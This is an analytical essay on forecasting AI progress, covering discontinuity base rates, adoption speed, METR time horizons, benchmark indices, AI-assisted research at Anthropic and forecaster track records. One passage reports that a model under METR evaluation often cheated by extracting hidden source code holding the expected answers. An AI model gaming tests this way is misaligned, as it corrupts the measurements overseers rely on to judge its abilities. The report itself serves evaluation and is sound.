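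Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats its figures as loose upper bounds for typical technologies, since people had suggested these trends precisely because they seemed to contain jumps.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to reduce this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read mostly the Wikipedia article on each and judged that 12 (24%) had gone through a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of these, or 4 of the 50 (roughly 10%), would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. For technologies that ever have such a jump, he estimated the chance of one at about 1% a year, so the rate for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year. His sample is better, but his measurements are much rougher because he relied on his own judgment rather than data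 series.

AI Impacts' own average was also about 0.1% a year for each trend. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because that average includes long stretches of ancient history with little data. The earliest big jump in Sempere's sample was printing, which he dates to 1450, and the next came in 1850. If jumps have become more common, an average over thousands of years will understate the modern rate, much as Davidson got a very low chance of AGI when he counted every year equally.

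At 0.1% a year, a single measure of performance has a 2% chance of a large jump within twenty years. AI has many measures, though, and a commenter on Sempere's post argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. With 100 independent abilities of this kind, the chance of at least one large jump would be about 10% every year. Real abilities are related, which lowers that figure, but forecasters who agree about the base rate can therefore still disagree about whether to expect a surprise. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump, and a 2% chance a year if it is going to have one. He admitted that he had no systematic method for this adjustment.

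Another commenter doubted that the distinction between smooth and sudden progress was useful at all. European ships may have improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs, who had not seen that progress. How sudden a technology seems to most people depends on when it reaches them and how fast it spreads.

### How long adoption takes

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, who had earlier rejected numerical estimates of extinction risk, published an influential essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that even rapid progress in AI research will change the economy slowly, because people and organisations take a long time to adapt. Their forecast leaves room for a very large eventual effect. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, notes that the term "normal technology" puts AI alongside technological revolutions such as electricity.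 In slides on the essay, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

The main precedent in *AI as Normal Technology* is the electrification of factories. According to a wiki summary of the paper, electric motors date from the 1880s and the resulting gains in factory productivity from the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. This brought little advantage, as O'Reilly recounts from a conversation with Narayanan. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and arranged them in the order of the work, which could require a new building and changes to the workers' jobs.

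Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, sets out the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through:

1. Invention, such as a new way of training AI models.
2. Innovation, in which companies turn inventions into products for particular uses.
3. Adoption, in which people and firms choose to use the products.
4. Diffusion, in which organisations, laws and customs change to make good use of them.

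Later stages of a technology's development also influence earlier ones, because developers learn from what happens when people use their products. If AI improves this way, slow diffusion will slow research too. A forty-year delay would also undercut forecasts of explosive growth, since even an eightfold rise in output is not explosive when spread over four decades.

The number of people using AI is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, even though AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. More than a billion people now use it, four years after the release of ChatGPT. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish instant access to a tool from meaningful integration, according to daily.dev's summary of their later guide. People can start using a chatbot in minutes because they already have a phone and an internet connection. To use AI for diagnoses, a hospital has to change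 its procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Similarly, a factory with one big electric motor had adopted electricity long before it gained much from it. Large gains in output across many industries within a few years would be much stronger evidence against the forecast.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, but it shows only that a slow start is compatible with either view. Earlier technologies would be a poor guide if AI removed the causes of delay. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, train its workers or manage the move to a new building. AI systems that could do such work would shorten delays caused by a lack of skilled people, but would do less about those caused by laws, existing contracts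 or public distrust. New companies might avoid many of these delays by organising their work around AI from the start.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, researchers develop superintelligent AI in relative isolation inside a laboratory, without needing wide adoption first. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this scenario with their own view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. According to daily.dev, they find middle ground hard to reach because the two sides make different assumptions about causes. The dispute is largely about whether AI must spread through the rest of the economy before it can become extremely powerful. The history of electric motors cannot settle this, because it shows how long factories took to change once a useful machine already existed.

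### Forecasting where growth will stop

Adoption of a technology must level off eventually, because no more than 100% of people can use it. This makes adoption a favourable case for forecasting where a trend will level off, but the level is still hard to predict. Theodore Modis forecast that internet use would level off at around 72%, while *Making AI Inevitable* puts American use at about 92% by early 2025 and still rising. The paper adds that Modis had described his forecast as notional and warned that later data could change the curve.

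The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to forecast largely because a small error in one year's data can change the estimate a great deal. The percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the quantity gets larger, so a forecaster can find the ceiling by extending that line to zero. Suppose internet use grows by 10% a year when half the population is online and by 5% a year when 60% is online. The growth rate has fallen by 5 percentage points while use has risen by 10, so it should reach zero when use has risen by another 10, at 70%. But if the second growth rate is really 7%, the same calculation puts the ceiling at 83%. A new product that gives more people a way to get online can also change the forecast a great deal.

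A forecast that ignores the ceiling is no safer. Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth of solar energy, which averaged 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while the world's total energy use grew by 2.6%. Solar supplied only 0.22% of that energy, but at these rates it would reach 20% in 2027. They presented this as a simple extrapolation without a reliable margin of error. 2027 is now a month away, and the actual share is far smaller. At the same rates, solar would have supplied all the world's energy by about 2032, so its growth had to slow within two decades.

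Modis expected growth to stop too early, and the solar calculation assumed that it would continue for too long. Both forecasters knew that the limit could not be above 100%, but the limit on a technology's performance is often unknown. A slowdown in the data may therefore be the approach to a ceiling or only a pause before the next improvement.

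## AI's own trend lines, and how well extending them has worked

A forecaster can also extend trends in AI itself, rather than trends drawn from steam engines or world output. These records cover only a few years and include no earlier revolution. But they describe the technology that people expect to cause the change, and new models arrive every few months, so forecasters soon learn when they are wrong.

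### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

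Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they relied on their own estimates. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve to its successes and failures. One can write the curve as

odds of success = (time horizon / task length)^*β*

Here *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. A model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86 has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task. In METR's data, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded half the time.

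The horizons lay close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates. They rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for the best model of early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that an exponential curve fitted these data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single measurement, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together. If all the horizons were ten times too long, a forecast based on them would be off by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years.

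METR has revised the trend line several times. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks and re-measured 14 models. The table gives doubling times in days. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data as of October 2026.

| Estimate | Models since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, as later revised | 207 | – | 143 (2024 models only) |
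| Original tasks, models to November 2025 | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| Enlarged set, January 2026 | 197 | 131 | 89 |
| METR's data, October 2026 | – | 129 | – |

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the enlarged set, the estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper although neither model had changed. The new set also has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis, found that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, though the relation has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

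### A forecast from 2025, checked in 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later. Extending the 2025 line from the first model to the second gives

1 hour × 2^(346/207) = 3.2 hours

METR first put the newer model at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12.0 after correcting a statistical mistake. The trend line would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so the forecast was about 13 months late. Measurement error probably does not explain the gap. The low end of METR's 95% range for a slightly older model, Claude Opus 4.5, was about half the central estimate, and half of 12 hours is still nearly twice the forecast.

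Kwa and colleagues had also calculated the 143-day doubling time for models released in 2024, and extending that trend would have given a forecast of 5.3 hours. They had little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on only a handful of models, but it was the better guide, just as the half-century before 1700 would have been a better guide to English output than the four centuries before it.

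Their main forecast was that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029. The same calculation now gives June 2027, if the horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 129 days. That date is within the range they gave for the case where the faster trend continued.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027. This can't currently be tested with METR's tasks, because they don't give reliable horizons for the newest models. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more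 than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

### Putting many tests on one scale

The research group Epoch AI avoids depending on a single set of tasks by merging many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. In a simple version,

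expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

where *a* measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. METR's curve has much the same form, but METR takes difficulty from human working time, while the index infers it from the models' scores.

Suppose model A scores 20% and model B scores 80% on an old test, and on a newer test B scores 20% and model C scores 80%. If *a* is the same for both tests, C is as far ahead of B as B is of A, even though A and C never took the same test. The index can therefore keep tracking progress after models have mastered the older tests, as long as some models have taken both old and new ones.

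Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then held the record at 169. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later. The record rose five points in the roughly two months between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, compared with the two or three expected at the old rate. Records always rise in steps, so one large step would be weak evidence of faster progress, but two companies reaching the same level makes a fluke less likely.

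### When AI helps to build AI

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from August to October 2026. METR's report of 5 November, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

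METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. With a great deal of uncertainty, it attributed most of the change to AI, about 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised.

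Other measures of AI's help give much larger numbers. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered such answers very weak evidence. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July METR (2026) worked out what this would mean for research. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives

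8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.8

so eight times as much code, with no help on other work, would make a researcher 2.8 times as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even then, a company whose researchers are 2.8 times as productive need not progress 2.8 times as fast, since experiments also need computing power.

The finding of a twofold speed-up has several weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Zvi thinks someone with access to only the public models could argue that progress jumped once in the spring of 2026 and otherwise continued at the same rate. Outsiders may therefore notice a change of slope months after it happens.

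Extending a straight line assumes that whatever drives progress keeps growing at its old pace. If AI does more of the research as it improves, the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is. But a speed-up caused by AI need not lead to further speed-ups. If AI's share of the research stopped growing, progress could continue at the new rate.

Suppose the rate of progress has just risen to 1.9 times its old value. The next three years will bring three years of progress at the old pace if the rate falls back, 5.7 years' worth if it stays at 1.9, and more than 12 if it is multiplied by 1.9 again at the start of the second year and of the third. The evidence for a bend is the same in all three cases. The test for acceleration fits two straight line segments to the scores, so it can show that the slope has changed but not whether it will go on changing. Forecasting that requires models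 of runaway research, whose parameters are uncertain. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

### Records that gave no warning

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple games that give the player no instructions or stated goal. People with no preparation solved all of them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best AI model scored 0.37%.

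| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score required a special setup, and ARC Prize scored the same model at 70.3% on the standard one. A change of setup can affect the score more than months of progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's version kept it.

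The scoring also makes improvement look sudden. The score for each level is the ratio of the number of actions a person needed to the number the AI needed, squared and capped at 100%. An AI that improves from ten times as many actions as a person to five times as many gains 3 points, from 1% to 4%, while one that improves from twice as many to the same number gains 75 points, from 25% to 100%.

Some of the gain may also be narrow. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on a private set of similar puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

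In March, forecasters had only scores near zero and no trend to extend. The history of earlier tests was more useful. In the contest for the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

Mathematics had a much longer history to extrapolate from, but that history was no better as a guide. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post of December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, so even a forecaster who expected every year to match that one would have predicted two in six months.

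One reason for the jump is that AI made it practical to attempt far more problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and announced in October that they had solved at least 372, each with computing equivalent to about three hours of reasoning with a public model. No group of mathematicians could have tried 4,000 hard problems in a few weeks, so even a success rate of roughly 9% produced an unprecedented number of results. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* counts 90 of the top 500 open problems among those solved, using a different ranking from djbinder's.

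Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. This faster-moving indicator might have given some warning, but most of those papers did not credit AI with a substantial research contribution, and the figure did not indicate how many famous problems would be solved by December.

### Which lines held

Extending a straight line worked best for measures that were already rising. The 2025 time-horizon forecast was right that horizons would keep doubling, but within a year its dates proved about a year too late. The Epoch index rose steadily for about two years before the November scores beat its trend. In both cases, extending the line would have given a better forecast than expecting progress to stop.

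The count of resolved problems and the first ARC-AGI-3 scores were useless for this purpose because both stay low until AI passes some level of ability. METR's formula shows how steady progress can produce this pattern. On a benchmark made up entirely of 100-hour tasks, with *β* at 0.86, a model with a one-hour horizon would score about 2%. Multiplying the horizon by ten would raise the score to 12%, and doing so again would raise it to 50%. A forecaster could have seen this rise coming by tracking horizons, but would have had little sign of it from the first score alone. Similarly, the jump in speed that came with intercontinental missiles followed from steadier progress in rockets.

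All these forecasts predicted too little progress, but they are a poor sample for estimating how often AI falls short of a trend. They are prominent cases, and people talk most about a test when AI has just done surprisingly well on it. The errors are therefore weak grounds for adjusting new forecasts toward faster progress.

### From tests to the economy

A trend in AI scores does not translate in any obvious way into changes in wages, output or the way people live. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that it may not even show how fast AI is improving. A higher score usually means a better model, but each extra point need not represent the same amount of improvement. For example, if an index gives models from three successive years scores of 100, 110 and 130, progress seems to have doubled in speed. A different index could rank the same models in the same order but score them 100,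 115 and 130, which would show steady progress.

This objection applies to the finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, although the growing share of research that Claude leads is evidence of change that does not depend on the index. Time horizons are easier to interpret because their unit is human working time, but that time depends on who does the work. When METR tested models on real problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work by an experienced staff member.

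Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR itself says an eight-hour time horizon doesn't imply that AI can automate jobs. METR's test tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. But Kwa and colleagues found that performance on messier tasks was improving at a similar rate, so messiness may delay the effects on jobs more than it prevents them.

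An ability also has to be put to use. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argues that American firms will not hand over control just because AI reaches a record horizon. When they do use AI, the value of their work may not rise as much as its speed. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey, partly because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would not otherwise have been worth doing. In mathematics, where AI's results are easiest to verify, a group of Fields medallists objected that solving famous problems in bulk could bring more answers without more understanding.

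Kwa and colleagues proposed that AI's effects could become transformative at a time horizon of one month, partly because new employees typically begin to be useful after about that long. This is a reasonable guess, but the trend can only help estimate when AI will reach that horizon. The claim that society will change at that point needs separate evidence.

Revenue is a more direct measure of economic value than any test, since customers pay only for what they find useful. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Combined growth could have accelerated this way without either of the main companies speeding up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's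 tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Hanson's sum of exponentials accelerates for the same reason. If a company with revenue of $100 billion kept growing tenfold a year, its revenue would roughly equal the present output of the world economy in three years, so growth this fast will have to slow soon unless the economy itself grows explosively.

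## How forecasters have done when AI surprised them

People who forecast AI can weigh news, expert opinion and base rates as well as extrapolate past trends. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest to measure how well they do this.

### A contest on test scores

Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. About 60 to 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, giving ranges as well as central estimates.

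| Benchmark | Content | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was fast, because the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Progress was slower than forecast only on the altered images, which test whether AI stays reliable when someone tries to mislead it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat unexpectedly fast progress as a danger in itself, because safety measures then fall behind.

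Chance affected the size of the MATH error. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had waited one more day, the record would have been below the forecast of 12.7%. The scoring was also lopsided because a record can't fall. That forecast could be at most 6 points too high, but as much as 87 points too low.

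The forecasters had little incentive to work hard, since the average payout was about $20 a question. Hypermind also limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which faced no such limit. Samotsvety put the chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years later, at only about one in four.

Forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts he had published in July 2022. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but expected only 72.5% on MMLU, and the result was again far outside their range.

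To forecast scores on MATH, Steinhardt extended a trend and also listed possible improvements, such as training on more mathematics and better ways of prompting a model to reason in steps. He thought these could easily add 14 percentage points. The actual gain was about 18, and much of it came from sources he had named, although he forgot that newer models would also learn from more data. This is some evidence for reasoning from the details of the case. But he noted that two results are a small sample, and he made these forecasts just after a large surprise, when he already knew in which direction he had been wrong.

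### Generalists and specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared experts with *superforecasters* on a much wider range of questions. The experts specialized in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The superforecasters were generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, who tend to start from base rates. The 169 participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade those who disagreed with them.

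So far, 38 of the questions have resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of the four main AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
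| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they too gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. Better language models helped with all four results, so the results are not independent tests.

How the superforecasters reasoned may have mattered less than what they had read, since a forecaster who starts from past results can still fail if those results are a month out of date. In the tournament's early stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed Minerva, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it.

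That explanation does not work for spending on AI training, which already followed a clear trend. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts the superforecasters' expected growth at 6% to 11% a year and the experts' at 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34% to 91%. Over eight years, 11% growth multiplies spending by 2.3, while 34% growth multiplies it by 10. On a related question about training by 2030, the experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, so persuasion probably made the better-informed group less accurate.

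Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. The AI results alone are therefore a poor reason to trust experts in every field.

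Individual forecasters in either group did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules have an advantage on such questions, which are very unlike a forecast of transformative change.

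The tournament's organisers had also hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Months of argument barely changed either group's estimates. Accuracy on the questions that later resolved had almost no correlation with beliefs about the long-term risks, so it did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

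### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to turn their disagreement about the shape of AI progress into testable forecasts. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress. He argued that in a field that attracts a lot of money, people usually notice a new approach while it is still worse than the old one. They can then track the progress of both and see roughly when the new one will overtake the old. Yudkowsky thought that AI might have modest effects until it passed some critical level, and then become far more powerful very quickly.

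Christiano counted a take-off as sudden if world output doubled within one year before it had ever doubled within four. He gave this a probability of about 30%, and the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky described 10% to 20%. He had chosen the threshold to exceed anything in history, but a reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two proportionally similar breaks in estimates of the ancient economy, around the start of farming. Christiano accepted the correction, though he distrusted the ancient figures.

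Another reader objected that the theory depends on how one defines a "field". When the Wright brothers began, many people were working on flight, counting balloons and airships, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. After any sudden advance, a defender of smooth progress could say that the successful approach had been a small, separate field. Christiano answered that the same argument would apply to solar panels or rockets, so if it were right, abrupt progress should be common in the historical record, and he thought it was rare.

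Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed about much of the near future, which made it hard to find a useful bet. They did differ on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. The Metaculus crowd also thought a gold medal was distant, though after AI did surprisingly well on the MATH benchmark in 2022, it moved its expected date from about ten years away to about seven.

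AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, though they failed to solve the sixth and hardest problem. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of forecasts for 2026, reports that several systems had perfect scores a year later. It also reports that AI had not yet passed a much harder test, writing an excellent ten-hour text adventure game from a one-paragraph request.

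Yudkowsky gave the correct outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should have moved to odds of about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. This is weak evidence, and it bears more on the speed of progress than on its smoothness. Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold in 2024, so the later medal could fit Christiano's picture of gradual improvement, but at a faster pace than he expected.

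### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version October 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey a year earlier had given 2060. The date for full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, moved from 2164 to 2116.

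These two dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Respondents were told in both questions to consider what was feasible and to ignore adoption. The 69-year gap therefore should not reflect the need for economic deployment, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives as part of the explanation. It seems to come largely from the wording. The occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of obstacles that the abstract word "task" did not.

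Wording also affects forecasts when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its probability by a given year. The second group's answers implied later dates. The RAND review puts such effects at 10 to 15 years, about as large as the shift between the two surveys. But both surveys used the same wording, so wording does not explain why the dates moved earlier, and the direction of that change is better evidence than either date.

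When the review appeared in early 2026, this was still the most recent large survey of researchers. Its answers are now three years old.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun asking experts much more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly, alongside about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Early in the project, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. They gave a 20% chance for 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

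In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed.

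Both groups' forecasts almost exactly match the result of doubling 1.5 hours every 207 days, METR's original long-run rate. Doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, gives 5.8 hours. The forecasters may have reached their figures in other ways, but they would have done better to use the recent trend. The median expert also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, but extrapolating from the new result gives early 2027, even with the slower doubling time.

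Respondents to the same survey also estimated where AI would fall on a scale of historical importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance of level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of level 10, or about a one-in-three chance of transformative change within 14 years. The superforecasters' total was only slightly lower. Experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier had both raised their ratings, the superforecasters by more.

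The experts' dates for AGI look cautious by comparison. The panel defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, assuming they would, a median date of 2050. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected a minority to disagree. The institute corrected its report and its introductory post, *Introducing LEAP*.

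The newest questions are harder to score because nobody will know for many years whether the forecasts were accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, in which panellists considered what rapid AI progress might do for health. Their forecasts included a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

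### Economists and the rapid scenario

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) shows how much forecasts of AI's effects can differ from forecasts of its abilities. The researchers surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts.

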